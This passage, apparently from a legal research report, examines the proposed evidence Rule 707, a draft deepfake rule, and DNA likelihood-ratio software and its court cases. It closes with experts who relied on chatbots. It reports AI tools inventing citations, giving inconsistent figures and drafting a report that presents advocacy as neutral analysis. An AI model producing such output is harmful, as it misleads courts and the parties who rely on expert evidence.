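The note recognizes that a system may reach a result that nobody can explain, and says that in most such cases the judge should find the method unproven. The proponent may instead call an expert to describe how the developer trained the system, and use validation studies to show that errors are rare. Proponents of evidence from modern neural networks would usually need this alternative, because even the developers can seldom fully explain a particular answer. Admissibility would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the validation studies, which is awkward because developers write many of those studies themselves.

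If the judge admits the output, there may be nobody to question about it. The opponent could still challenge it with contrary data, an expert witness, or evidence that the system has contradicted itself, but the draft note treats the loss of cross-examination as a real concern. Its suggested limiting instruction would warn jurors that the output can be wrong and that they should not trust it just because it came from a machine, though judges would not have to give the instruction. Experiments can test how well jurors follow such instructions.

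### Who wants the rule

Much of the disagreement is over whether parties are already putting AI conclusions before juries without an expert. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that they are, especially in criminal cases, and that the time for a rule has come. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, said that defenders already see this evidence. She used the example of Cellebrite, a company whose tools copy the contents of phones. A mirror image of a phone is a reading, in this report's terms, and may need no expert. But if investigators feed that image into an AI tool to find patterns or infer who is connected to whom, the tool is making inferences as an analyst would, and she thinks a judge should be able to demand that someone vouch for it.

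The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, called the problem anticipatory and argued that trial judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She also worried that prosecutors might have to defend anew each of the many established technologies that partly rely on AI.

Both offices have an interest, since prosecutors offer most of the machine results in criminal trials and defenders have to answer them. Published rulings cannot settle which office is right, because courts write no opinion on an AI analysis when the defendant pleads guilty after seeing it or the defense lawyer fails to object. Defenders would notice these unpublished cases.

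Business groups had a different worry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy center that promotes free enterprise, applauded the aim of the 2025 text but argued that it would probably bring more unreliable evidence into court. A rule that spells out how to admit machine output without an expert may encourage lawyers to try it, and some other commenters shared this concern. Roth replied in her comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*: "On the contrary, the status quo already allows this." She is right about current law, but the foundation may still be right about how lawyers would respond, because many would not think of leaving out the expert until a rule described the possibility. The redraft partly addresses this worry by normally requiring an expert.

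In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, asked the committee to return at its October meeting to the initial question of whether any rule is necessary. It also questioned whether a rule would remain workable for companies as the technology changes. The rule might well apply to AI logs from a manufacturer's own products when the manufacturer wants to use them in its defense.

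### If an expert is ordinarily necessary, does Rule 702 already do the work?

According to Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association emphatically opposed Rule 707 as redundant, because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The redraft seems to strengthen the association's case. A proponent who has to find an expert anyway might as well call that expert to testify, and then Rule 702 applies.

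This argument is weakest in its claim that Rule 702 already applies. The rule governs a witness who testifies as an expert, and B's paralegal does not testify as one. If B offers the report with only a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which allows a qualified person to vouch for an electronic process, no one testifies at all. A's lawyer can object that the paralegal is giving an expert opinion in disguise. That objection should succeed if the paralegal says, "A would have stopped." It is less certain to succeed if she says only, "This is what the program printed," because the opinion then comes from the program, which is not a witness.

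That leaves Rule 901(b)(9), the low standard that the AirTag testimony met. Under Rule 707, the judge herself would have to be persuaded that the program was more likely than not reliable. For B's crash report, one successful test on a known crash might be enough under Rule 901(b)(9), but it would not be nearly enough under Rule 707.

Two points weaken the case for the redraft. First, judges could get the same result without a new rule if appeals courts held that an opinion needs an expert's foundation whether a person or a machine produced it, and such a holding might come before December 2029. Second, the strictest of Capra's three versions would have been redundant once in force, as was more or less conceded in the minutes, because an expert would have had to testify in every case. Rule 707 would still have a separate function under the compromise version because that version lets some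 machine output reach the jury without a witness, which is the feature its critics like least.

Neither side dwelt in May on the burden the rule would place on poor defendants. It would bind defendants as well as prosecutors, so a defendant with little money who wants to use an AI analysis of surveillance footage to support an alibi would ordinarily have to pay for an expert too, or persuade the judge that her case is exceptional.

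### Would the definition cover a GPS estimate?

A satellite receiver works out where it is from the travel times of radio signals. For each satellite it has one equation,

*r* = *d* + *c* × *b*,

where *r* is the distance that the signal's travel time implies, *d* is the true distance to the satellite, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error in the receiver's own clock. The receiver has to find four unknowns, three for its position and one for *b*, so it needs at least four satellites. An error of one millionth of a second in the clock would put a distance out by about 300 meters. Many receivers then smooth the result by predicting where they should be a moment later and correcting the prediction with the next set of signals.

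Read literally, the redraft's definition covers GPS. People set the objective, the device makes a prediction, and the prediction moves a dot on a map, which is at least a virtual environment. The rule's other condition does not exclude GPS either, because a person who calculated a position from satellite timings would need to be an expert.

The draft note points to a fuller description in the 2020 statute, under which AI systems turn what they perceive into models and use those models to formulate options. That sounds more like machine learning than a basic GPS receiver, which uses equations supplied by engineers and does not build a model from data. On this reading, a plain GPS position would fall outside the rule. I suspect most judges would prefer this reading, if only to avoid holding hearings on routine GPS evidence.

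Phones rarely determine their location from satellites alone. They also use nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers, and a phone maker may use a trained model to combine these signals. Shapiro's complaint about mixed technologies applies here. Two phones could show the same location, yet Rule 707 might cover only one of them because of a design choice that neither the owner nor the opposing lawyer can see.

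The exemption for judicial notice might settle the matter, but the draft is inconsistent about what it exempts. The rule's text refers to *facts* that a court may notice, which would include the distance from St. Louis to Chicago but not the location of a defendant's phone at 2 a.m. The note refers to an AI process whose *reliability* is open to notice, which could exempt every ordinary GPS position. Shapiro called judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Roth expected courts to settle on a list after a transition period.

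Roth had earlier proposed the phrase "computer-generated conclusions", which would make coverage depend on what the output does rather than on how engineers built the system. Both phrases leave hard cases, but hers would at least let a judge decide whether the rule applies by looking at the exhibit. The choice of phrase also matters for simpler systems. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, added and subtracted but made no predictions, so a US court would probably find that the redraft did not cover figures from a similar system.

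### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

Rule 707 applies to output that its proponent acknowledges is AI-generated, so it does not address deepfakes, which are realistic AI fabrications presented as genuine. The committee has a working draft of a separate rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but has never published it for comment. An opponent who alleges a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. At present, testimony from a witness who says she recognizes the people in a video can be enough to get it before a jury. Under the draft, that testimony would ordinarily not be enough once the opponent had made the initial showing, because she might recognize the people in a good fake just as easily.

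Shapiro asked how anyone could make that showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at circumstances, such as which device a file came from. Furman thought a defendant's sworn statement that he was not the person in the video might be enough. If so, the threshold is low, and prosecutors could often face the heavier burden.

The committee has held back mainly because there have been few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 45 percent responded. Of those 931 judges, 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. A narrow majority of the others still favored amending the rules. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case, which Brinsa (2026) traced through the court records in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. An informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual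 material, and a grand jury indicted someone based on it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that purported to show a real witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeated expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case as a sanction. She needed no special rule, but the fake was poor. The day after the committee's October meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that AI fabrications could challenge the courts. Capra had told the committee in May that the companies that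 build these tools cannot reliably detect the tools' output.

### State rules

Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the delay in Washington affects them too. State courts may also face the problem sooner, as Furman noted, because they handle family disputes, where a parent can easily fake a threatening voicemail.

Louisiana has adopted its own rule, which since August 2025 has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who should have known that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing this. The duty falls on the person best able to ask the client where a video came from, but it doesn't cover plaintiffs without a lawyer, like those in *Mendones*.

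A New York bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, comes closer to Rule 707. It separates evidence that AI created from evidence that AI merely processed. The proponent of either kind would have to establish that the AI was reliable and accurate, and AI-created evidence would also need substantial support from independent, admissible evidence. The support requirement would stop a party from resting a whole case on a program's report, which Rule 707 would not. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed a Rule 707 and a revision of Rule 901 as in draft in January 2025, but gave only the rule numbers.

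According to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), the province's Civil Rules Committee has draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text ready in November 2026. The rules would apply only in civil cases, whereas the federal defenders' complaints about unexplained AI analysis come from criminal cases.

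## DNA software that reports how strongly evidence points to a suspect

Proposed Rule 707 targets machine output that reaches a jury without an expert. Results from DNA software are usually presented by an expert, who can explain them and face cross-examination. The two programs that US laboratories use most for mixed samples are TrueAllele, sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. Both analyze a sample that may hold several people's DNA and report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the laboratory's data are if the suspect contributed than if someone else did. In this report's terms, the ratio is an inference, but it becomes something close to a conclusion if an expert, a lawyer or a judge words it carelessly.

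### From a mixed stain to a ratio

A laboratory examines sites where a short stretch of DNA repeats and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one number from each parent, so a person's result at a site is a pair, such as 12 and 15. The laboratory copies these stretches many times, and an instrument draws a chart with a peak for each number it detects, with taller peaks for larger amounts of DNA.

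Suppose one site on the chart has peaks about 900 units high at 12 and 15, and peaks about 200 units high at 14 and 17. The natural explanation is that one person with the pair 12 and 15 left roughly four-fifths of the DNA and a second person with 14 and 17 left the rest. Pairing 12 with 14 would mean one person's two numbers had peaks of very different heights. Small samples are harder to interpret because a real number may not appear and the copying process adds small false peaks beside the true ones.

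Analysts traditionally ignored any peak below a fixed height. The newer programs, known as probabilistic genotyping software, estimate how likely each peak is to be real. DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, the leading New York decision, describes how TrueAllele does this:

1. The analyst loads the chart data and sets the conditions, including the number of contributors.
2. The program proposes a pair of numbers for each contributor at each site, along with each person's share of the DNA, and works out what peaks that combination should produce.
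3. It compares those peaks with the real ones, alters the combination and repeats the process many times, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It returns most often to combinations that fit well, and how often it visits each pair gives that pair's probability.
4. Only then does the program bring in the suspect's profile. At each site it divides the probability of the suspect's pair by how common that pair is in a reference population, then multiplies the results for all the sites.

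If the program gives the suspect's pair a probability of 0.8 and 4 percent of the population has that pair, the site contributes a factor of 20. Fifteen such sites multiply to 20¹⁵, or about 33 quintillion. If the suspect's pair gets a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.25, and enough sites like that bring the product below 1, which means the data point away from the suspect. STRmix calculates its ratio differently but compares the same two hypotheses.

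### What a ratio of 1,000 means

A likelihood ratio changes the odds that a person contributed DNA, and the result depends on what the odds were before:

odds after the DNA evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

Suppose the only thing known about a man is that he lives in a town of 10,000 people, any one of whom could have left the DNA. His odds of being the source are 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 9 percent. The probability is this low because roughly ten of the other 9,999 residents would fit the data as well as he does.

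Suppose instead that the other evidence had already made it as likely as not that he was the source. The same DNA evidence, with the same ratio, then gives odds of 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9 percent.

The odds before the DNA evidence depend on eyewitnesses, alibis, confessions and the other evidence in the case. The DNA expert has not heard most of that evidence and has no special skill in judging it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, in its 2015 reporting guideline, therefore has experts give the probability of their findings under each hypothesis, not the probability of the hypotheses themselves. In the United States, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, which advises the FBI, recommends phrases to accompany likelihood ratios. A ratio from 2 to 99 gives "limited support" to a hypothesis, one from 100 to 9,999 "moderate support," and one of a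 million or more "very strong support." These phrases describe the strength of the evidence and leave the probability of guilt to the fact-finder.

People who commit the prosecutor's fallacy skip that step. An expert may properly testify, "These results are 1,000 times more probable if he contributed than if an unrelated person did." The mistake is to restate this as "It is 1,000 times more probable that he contributed," which is right only if the odds were even before the DNA evidence was considered. Jurors who hear the second sentence may think the expert has already weighed the rest of the case. Jurors are not the only people who make this mistake, and experiments described later in this report test how people understand such numbers.

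Kaye (2022), in *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, shows that New York's highest court misinterpreted a DNA statistic in *Wakefield*. The opinion gave 1 in 1,088 as the probability that an unrelated person had left DNA on a murder victim's collar, but the figure was the chance that the test would fail to exclude a randomly chosen person. In a county of about 150,000 people, the test would leave about 138 possible sources. If all of them were equally likely at the start, the probability that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant would be 137 in 138. Kaye says that equal likelihood is unrealistic, but the calculation shows how far the court's reading could be from the truth.

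The court worded TrueAllele's much larger ratios in the same way, but this had less effect because the fallacy misleads most when ratios are modest. A ratio of 5.88 billion turns odds of 1 to 149,999 into about 39,000 to 1.

Even near-certainty about whose DNA was found does not establish guilt, because a likelihood ratio for the source does not show how the DNA got there. In *Wakefield*, a defense expert agreed that the defendant's DNA was on the victim's collar and on the cord used to strangle him, but testified that it could have got there indirectly, through an object or another person. The defendant did not dispute that he had been in the victim's home.

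### People v. Wakefield

In April 2010 someone strangled a man in his home in Schenectady County, New York, with the cord of a guitar amplifier. The state police laboratory sampled the cord, the victim's forearm, and the front and back of his shirt collar. Because it ignored faint peaks, it could use only 4 of 15 sites for the forearm and the back of the collar, and it could calculate nothing for the other two samples. Prosecutors sent the same data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele, which uses the faint peaks, gave these ratios for John Wakefield's DNA:

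| Sample | Police laboratory | TrueAllele |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm | 1 in 422 | 56.1 million |
| Cord | No figure | 5.88 billion |
| Front of collar | No figure | 303 billion |
| Back of collar | 1 in 1,088 | 170 quintillion |

Jurors heard the figures in both columns, although the two measure different things. The laboratory's figure is the chance that a random person would fit the mixture, while TrueAllele's compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses.

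New York courts admit a novel scientific technique only if the relevant scientists generally accept it, a rule called the *Frye* test after a 1923 decision. Under *Daubert*, general acceptance is only one of five factors. At a 2014 hearing before the trial judge, Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, testified that TrueAllele had been through about 25 validation studies. Perlin had taken part in most of them. The defense called no expert at the hearing. The judge admitted the results, and a jury convicted Wakefield of murder and robbery.

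The Court of Appeals affirmed in April 2022. Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for four of the seven judges, relied on studies in which TrueAllele had analyzed samples of known makeup. She reasoned that if the program gives correct answers on those samples, scientists can accept it without reading its source code. Wakefield also had a procedural problem, because he had demanded the code from prosecutors, who did not possess it. After they refused, he never went to the judge to show why he needed it and ask for a disclosure order.

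Kaye reviewed the six studies in the hearing record that bore on accuracy. In the most useful one, researchers from Cybergenetics and a California crime laboratory mixed DNA from known people and compared the results with thousands of randomly generated profiles. For two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA, none of 600,000 comparisons wrongly favored inclusion, and the program excluded no true contributors. For five-person mixtures, it wrongly favored inclusion in 1,301 of 1.5 million comparisons and excluded true contributors in 9 of 50 cases. Kaye concluded that the program separates contributors from others very well within its range, but that the studies could not establish whether a ratio of 5.88 billion should have been much lower.

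If a DNA program's likelihood ratios are accurate, it should give a ratio of 1,000 or more to at most one in 1,000 people whose DNA is not in the sample. A few hundred thousand comparisons with such people can therefore reveal whether a program exaggerates ratios in the thousands, but checking a ratio of several billion the same way would take billions of comparisons.

Wakefield also argued that the source code was the real witness against him, and that the Confrontation Clause entitled him to face it. The court agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, since Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. It rejected the rest of the argument, because nobody can cross-examine source code and both Perlin and the laboratory analyst had testified. Coleman's theory of confrontation requires a live witness closely connected with the system. Perlin was one, but Wakefield's lawyers had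 to question him about code they had never seen.

Judge Rivera, joined by Judges Wilson and Troutman, thought the trial judge should have excluded the results. She noted that TrueAllele had 170,000 lines of code, that its developers had not kept earlier versions, and that only one of the published studies identified the version it tested. She discounted Perlin's studies because he had a financial interest in them, and the state police laboratory's because it had invested in the software. She wrote that publishing the underlying formulas without the code was like a student pointing to the right equation and giving an answer without showing the work. She still voted to affirm because three witnesses had testified that Wakefield admitted the killing and she found the other evidence overwhelming.

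The two opinions differ over what testing can show. Validation on known samples tests the chemistry, the statistics and the code together, but a few dozen samples will probably miss a fault that affects one case in a thousand. Reading the code can reveal such a fault, but not how well the model describes real DNA. There is evidence that code review is worthwhile. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), a federal judge ordered New York City in 2016 to open the code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and the examination uncovered a flaw that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The makers of STRmix have acknowledged bugs that affected 60 cases in Australia.

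### Access to the source code

Before *Wakefield*, courts in Pennsylvania, California and Nebraska had also rejected arguments that TrueAllele could not be used unless its code was disclosed. But in 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ruled for the defendant, Corey Pickett, in *State v. Pickett*. Prosecutors had wanted to keep the code from the defense while proving at a *Frye* hearing that TrueAllele was reliable. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021) explains that Pickett offered to have his expert sworn to secrecy. According to a list of rulings kept by Cybergenetics, the trial judge issued a protective order within a month of the appeals ruling.

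A protective order answers much of the company's objection because rivals never see the code. It is also consistent with the view of Judge Rivera, who noted that New York's highest court had left open whether to grant such an order in a future case. By then some developers had started offering limited access voluntarily. The press release *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (PR Newswire, 2019) reports that a Washington judge refused to compel prosecutors to hand over the STRmix code because its owners would show it to defense experts on request. Cybergenetics has agreed to conditional access in some cases and refused it in others.

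Access to the code has not made much difference in court so far. A defendant who wins it still needs someone with the time and money to read the code. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, ruled on STRmix evidence against a man accused of murdering a family of four. New Jersey had by then adopted a test similar to *Daubert*, and the judge heard twelve days of testimony and argument. Computer scientists for the defense called a comprehensive review of the software essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had read the supporting documents and found them lacking. The judge admitted the evidence and found that the two laboratories had applied STRmix reliably. He was right that the lack of a review doesn't prove the software is faulty. But he also remarked that the prosecution's experts were developers, early proponents and regular users of STRmix,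 which shows how few disinterested people know the program well.

Federal appeals judges have now backed TrueAllele as well. In *United States v. Anderson*, a trial judge, Brann (2023), admitted its results against a man accused of illegally possessing a gun. According to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, the Third Circuit affirmed on March 26, 2026, in a precedential opinion, which binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Defendants there will find it hard to exclude TrueAllele altogether, but they can still argue that it was unsuitable for their sample.

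### One bag of drugs, two ratios

Such an argument has more force if two respected programs give very different results for the same sample. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examined a federal case in which this happened with a faint mixture of DNA from a package of drugs. Both results favored the hypothesis that the defendant had *not* contributed, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. On the Scientific Working Group's scale, the STRmix result is limited support and the TrueAllele result is very strong support.

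Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, went through the results site by site. He traced the gap partly to differences in modeling, in the height below which the software ignored peaks, and in the estimated proportions of the mixture. He also traced it to a special procedure that TrueAllele used to assign ratios at some sites. He concluded that such results rest on assumptions that experts can reasonably dispute, and that laboratories should validate the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

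Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) replied in a published *Commentary on* his article that the programs had simply received different amounts of data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks. STRmix used 24, because the laboratory had set it to ignore anything below 40 units. They then ran STRmix on the same sample at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Peaks STRmix used | Ratio in favor of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
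| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (the laboratory's setting) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

This explains the gap well, and the figure at the lowest threshold in the table is close to TrueAllele's. But it is less reassuring about the ratio itself, because a setting that a laboratory chooses in advance changed the ratio from about 3 to about 30 million. The ratio also fell when the threshold dropped from 20 to 10 and STRmix included 16 more peaks, contrary to the letter's claim that more data always gave a stronger result.

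STRmix's developers also replied, agreeing that the results become more similar when the inputs do. But they thought it pointless and potentially dangerous to vary the threshold in a live case, because an analyst would end up with several ratios and no principled way to choose among them. They said a laboratory should set the threshold by asking whether the peaks it lets in are reliable data, which most laboratories have already done. This guards against an analyst choosing a threshold to get a preferred ratio, but a jury could still hear "24" without learning that another reasonable setting would have given millions.

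In this case the disagreement did little harm. Perlin and his colleagues report that the prosecutor dropped the more serious drug charge because of the DNA evidence and that the defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser one. If the ratios had pointed toward him, the gap between them could have decided the case. Starting from odds of 1 to 9,999 that he contributed DNA, a ratio of 24 gives a probability of about 0.2 percent, and a ratio of 1.2 million gives 99.2 percent.

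In *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins ran STRmix and TrueAllele at Virginia's state laboratory on 48 DNA mixtures they had made to resemble casework. The programs reached the same result (support, non-support or inconclusive) in about 91 percent of 152 comparisons. In 12 of the other 14, only one program was inconclusive, and in two the programs contradicted each other. Disagreements clustered among people who had left very little DNA. When the researchers reran seven of the 14 mixtures in STRmix with a threshold of 10 units, the results for those people moved closer to TrueAllele's.

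A 2026 review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, cites a STRmix validation across 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures that found consistent performance across equipment and mixture proportions. It also reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code is public, generally produce ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. These results are good grounds for trusting the software on ordinary samples, but the drug package was not one, and prosecutors have the most reason to use such programs when older methods have failed.

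### Choices the ratio does not display

A likelihood ratio depends on the hypotheses it compares. It usually compares the suspect with an unrelated person, but a relative is much harder to tell apart from the suspect. A full brother has at least a one-in-four chance of sharing both numbers at any site. Over 15 independent sites, a ratio comparing a man with his brother therefore cannot exceed 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, however good the data. If the alternative source of the collar DNA in Wakefield's case had been his brother, the ratio of 170 quintillion would have shrunk by a factor of more than 150 billion. The opinions mention no brother as a suspect, so comparing Wakefield with an unrelated person was reasonable. In a case where a brother lived in the house, the standard ratio would compare the suspect with the wrong alternative.

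The reference population matters too, because a pair of numbers in a DNA profile may be rare in one group and fairly common in another. TrueAllele's ratios in Thompson's case varied by a factor of about 14 depending only on the population used. In *Wakefield* the ratios compared the defendant with an unrelated Black person, but if someone else left the DNA, that person need not share the defendant's ancestry. Analysts can avoid guessing that person's ancestry by reporting ratios for several populations and relying on the one most favorable to the defendant.

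The number of contributors is often the hardest choice. Ten different numbers at one site mean at least five people, but six people can also show ten if they share some. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), the government wanted to use STRmix to link Francisco Ortiz to a gun. The analyst had assumed five contributors, which Criminal Legal News describes as a judgment call, noting that nobody had validated STRmix for six or more. A defense expert, Dan Krane, showed good reasons to think at least six people had handled the gun, and the federal court in San Diego excluded the result. Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)* (2025) summarizes a Minnesota judge's order excluding a claimed five-person mixture because it went beyond what the laboratory had validated.

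These defendants won by accepting that the software works and asking whether anyone had tested it on a sample like theirs. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended the same inquiry in 2017. *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (Thompson, 2023) reproduces a passage under which judges would check that published studies cover the amount and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the suspect's share of the mixture. A general finding that scientists accept the program doesn't show that such studies exist. In a 2025 case published by the New York State courts, a defendant challenged both STRmix and the way the city's medical examiner had estimated the number of contributors. Prosecutors replied that laboratories and courts had overwhelmingly adopted STRmix, which answers only the first challenge.

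Experts disagree about how to report uncertainty in the number of contributors. Thompson would have the laboratory report separate likelihood ratios for two and three contributors, so that the fact-finder sees how much the result depends on the assumption. STRmix's developers would treat the number as unknown and combine the possibilities into one ratio, which newer versions of the program can do for two consecutive numbers. A combined ratio is easier for jurors to use, and neither party gets to choose the number. But the software can combine only the possibilities that the analyst enters, and in *Ortiz* the dispute was over a possible sixth contributor. No laboratory had validated the program for six-person mixtures.

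## Expert witnesses who relied on a chatbot

Makers of DNA software build it for one task and test it on samples of known makeup. An expert who consults a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable studies to cite and often can't reconstruct how it produced its answers. Because a human expert adopts those answers, Rule 702 applies to them and proposed Rule 707 would not. But Rule 702 helps only if somebody finds out that the expert used a chatbot.

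### A damages figure checked with Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a beneficiary of a family trust accused the trustee of mismanaging it, partly by holding on to a property in the Bahamas. The case came before the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, which deals with estates and trusts. The beneficiary's damages expert, Charles Ranson, testified that he had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not remember what he had typed, name the sources behind Copilot's answers, or explain how the tool works. He said that people in his field generally accept such tools, but he cited no publication to support this.

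Judge Jonathan Schopf then asked Copilot himself for the value of $250,000 invested in a Vanguard index fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021. One court computer returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. A second returned $948,209.63, and a third a little over $951,000. The highest and lowest results differed by only about 0.3 percent, but Schopf thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

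Schopf's test measured whether the tool gives consistent answers, not whether they are correct. Three answers within $3,000 of one another could all be $100,000 too high if each ignored the same bad year. A better test would have compared them with the correct figure, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns. The experiment did establish that Ranson's missing prompt mattered, because if the same words produce different figures on different machines, nobody can recover Ranson's check by guessing what he asked.

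Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the judge should then hold a *Frye* hearing on whether the method is generally accepted. He also rejected the damages estimate on grounds unrelated to Copilot, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges. Lawyers have still cited *Weber* widely because few courts had addressed the subject before.

### Patent scores, invented articles and an axe

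The expert in *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a patent case in the Delaware federal court, had a similar difficulty, having relied on tools that score patents without being able to justify them. Such tools generally reduce a patent to a number, using features such as how often later patents cite it. Suppose a company pays $10 million to license a bundle of patents, and a tool gives one of them 30 of the bundle's 100 points, making its share $3 million. If the tool gave less weight to citations and the patent fell to 10 points, its share would be $1 million. An expert who can't justify the weights can't defend either figure.

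In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general was defending a state law restricting deepfakes that harm candidates or sway elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) recounts that he submitted a declaration on the dangers of AI by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who had drafted it with help from a language model. Two of the articles it cited did not exist, and a third citation named the wrong authors. Hancock explained that he had left himself notes in the draft to add references, and that the model had apparently filled them in.

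Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent but excluded the declaration, refused to let the attorney general file a corrected one, and wrote that the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility with her. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify the results.

Another court treated the same fault more leniently. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling on a Dr. Sawyer, who had also cited sources that an AI tool made up. The court allowed his opinions because they otherwise rested on reliable scientific methods, but suggested that he might be cross-examined on the citations and that the defense might recover costs. On appeal, District Judge Renée Marie Bumb found the question moot because she had already decided the case without a trial. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions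 To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes consequences ranging from mild admonishment to complete exclusion.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile given who had to judge each expert's credibility. Provinzino was deciding on an injunction without a jury, so she had to judge Hancock's credibility herself. Sawyer's opinions were meant for a jury, which could hear about the false citations and give his testimony less weight. But the milder ruling depends on the opinion having an independent basis, and a judge who finds invented sources in an expert's report has good reason to ask what else the chatbot supplied.

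The federal court for the Eastern District of New York let an expert testify even though he had consulted ChatGPT. His client was suing over an axe whose head had come loose, and he said the maker should have drilled through the head and handle and inserted a pin. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that the defendant challenged his testimony because, after completing his report, he had asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a "hammer head to the handle." ChatGPT could not have shaped an opinion he had already written down. His question also left the answer open, so the reply could have contradicted him by recommending another method, such as glue.

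### The Watson Grinding report

In the early hours of January 24, 2020, an employee of Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, in Houston, switched on a light and ignited propylene gas that had leaked overnight. The explosion killed two employees and a nearby resident. Casady (2026) reports in *Fourth Bellwether Trial in Watson Grinding Explosion MDL Against 3M Begins* that more than 2,600 plaintiffs sued. Courts handled the suits together before trial and sent a few groups of plaintiffs to juries first, as test cases.

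Watson went bankrupt, and the plaintiffs pursued 3M, which serviced the plant's gas detection system. They allege poor servicing let the leak go unnoticed. 3M blames Watson's managers. Its lawyer told the fourth jury that the managers had failed to make sure staff shut the gas valves every night. She also pointed to service invoices on which technicians had noted, page after page, that the detectors were not communicating properly with the plant's control computer.

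For that trial, 3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer at KnightHawk Engineering, to assess whether its technician had met the standard of care. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), an article by a working expert witness, gives Autenrieth's rate as $475 an hour and his total fee as $90,000, which works out to about 190 hours. His report was 30 pages long.

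The plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious when one of them found a five-page document, called a "citation overlay," that looked machine-written. They paused Autenrieth's deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs. He returned with 350 pages. *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026) reports that his first request, on June 10, was for an exceptional report "defending the standard of care of 3M" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault." According to Irish Legal News' *US*, he also wanted it to show how his background suited him to give the opinion.

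A draft arrived seventeen minutes later. It opened in the neutral language experts use, stating that its author had been asked to evaluate whether 3M met the standard of care. It later left legal fault to the court but put 3M's "technical causative responsibility" at 0 percent. A Texas jury in such a case assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame, so the draft contained a number for the jury's verdict form under a technical name. In another exchange, Autenrieth uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

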